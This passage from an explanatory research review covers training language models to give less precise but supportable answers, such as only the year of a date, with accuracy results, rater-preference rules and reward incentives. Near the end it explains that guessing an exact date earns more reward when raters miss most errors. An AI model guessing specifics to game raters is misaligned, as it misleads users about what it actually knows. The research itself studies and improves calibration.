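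A fixed limit that cut every date to the year raised Ministral's accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53% and Gemma's from 50% to 83%. Almost three fifths of Ministral's original failures therefore had the right year and failed only because the date was more precise than that. A few of these full dates may have been correct, because the scoring rejects any date more precise than the one in Wikidata. The people in the test are also famous, and a model might know the year less often for small bridges.

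Ministral scored higher after training than under a fixed limit of always giving only the year, although fewer of its dates were correct. The trained model could still give the exact days it had learned, which the fixed limit rules out.

A control experiment with LFM suggests that the choice of training answers caused the improvement. When Ellinger and Groh trained the model on rewritten versions of its own single answers, without looking for agreement, it did slightly worse than before. Training it on the same questions with answers that reflected agreement raised its accuracy on dates from 14% to 58%.

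The results for Gemma are less encouraging. After training, its score on places fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant, and on dates the fixed limit scored higher than training did. Telling the untrained Gemma to give a broader answer when unsure of the details raised its score on places to 0.33, the best result of any method.

On new kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or owns a company, the untrained Gemma declined to answer 51% of the time and gave wrong answers 24% of the time. After training, it declined 3% of the time. Its correct answers rose from 25% to 36%, but its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring agreement among only 80% of replies may have encouraged it to answer too often. Gemma also saw few examples of declining, since "I don't know" was the right response to only 105 of its 4,339 training questions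 about dates and places. A developer who trains a model to be less specific should check that it still declines to answer when it doesn't know.

All four models learned to connect detail with confidence. In three sets of questions outside the main test, they were more likely to become vaguer on questions where the untrained model had been less confident.

The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. If wrong answers carry no penalty, training lowers all four models' scores on places and Qwen's score on dates. In that case, Ministral's score on places falls from 0.44 to 0.11 because the trained model often declines to answer or names only a country.

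### Whether raters would accept "1931"

Ellinger and Groh report that the three smaller models' new answers were "preferred" to the old ones, but they used a rule to decide which answer was preferred. The rule ranks a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more specific one wins. Qwen's new answers won 39% of comparisons and lost 14%, while Gemma's won 14% and lost 49%. Human annotators judged which answers were more specific and which were correct, but were not asked which they would rather receive.

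The rule can also favour answers that few people would want. It counts empty statements as correct, such as saying that an author wrote the book. When Ellinger and Groh compared such statements with each model's answers, the statements won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

Yaniv and Foster's results suggest that raters may reject an answer that is too vague to use, though "1931" is far more useful than a range such as "50–300". But Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people give less specific answers themselves to balance accuracy against informativeness, so raters should be familiar with the practice.

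Readers may understand a vague answer as a sign of uncertainty. In Zhang and Schwarz's study of project durations, people gave a range 140 days wide for "1 year" but only 84 days wide for "52 weeks". A reader who sees "1931" might likewise infer that the chatbot doesn't know the day. The chatbot could then be honest about its limits without the hedges that raters tend to penalize. A hedge is also less clear about what is in doubt, because "probably 14 May 1931" could mean that the day, the month or the year is uncertain.

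None of these studies asked ordinary chatbot users to choose between a precise guess and a less specific answer that the model could support. Goren and colleagues came closest by comparing original answers with vaguer ones, but language models did most of the judging.

With Ellinger and Groh's values in the formula for guessing, guessing "14 May 1931" would still earn more on average than answering "1931" if raters noticed fewer than about 27% of errors. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught roughly 21% of the errors in ordinary answers. Some rating guidelines also favour specific answers, although the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to favour vague ones. Preference training after Ellinger and Groh's method could therefore make a model's answers either more specific or more vague.

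Developers could train models to give suitably precise answers without relying on raters. Yona and colleagues suggest using DRAG as a reward in RLHF, so that a model gets a higher reward for answers as specific as its own replies can support. Jiang and colleagues used DPO in a similar way to train their rewriting model. The preferred version of each claim was the one whose vagueness matched the requested confidence, so no rater had to choose between a version that gave the exact day and one that gave only the year.
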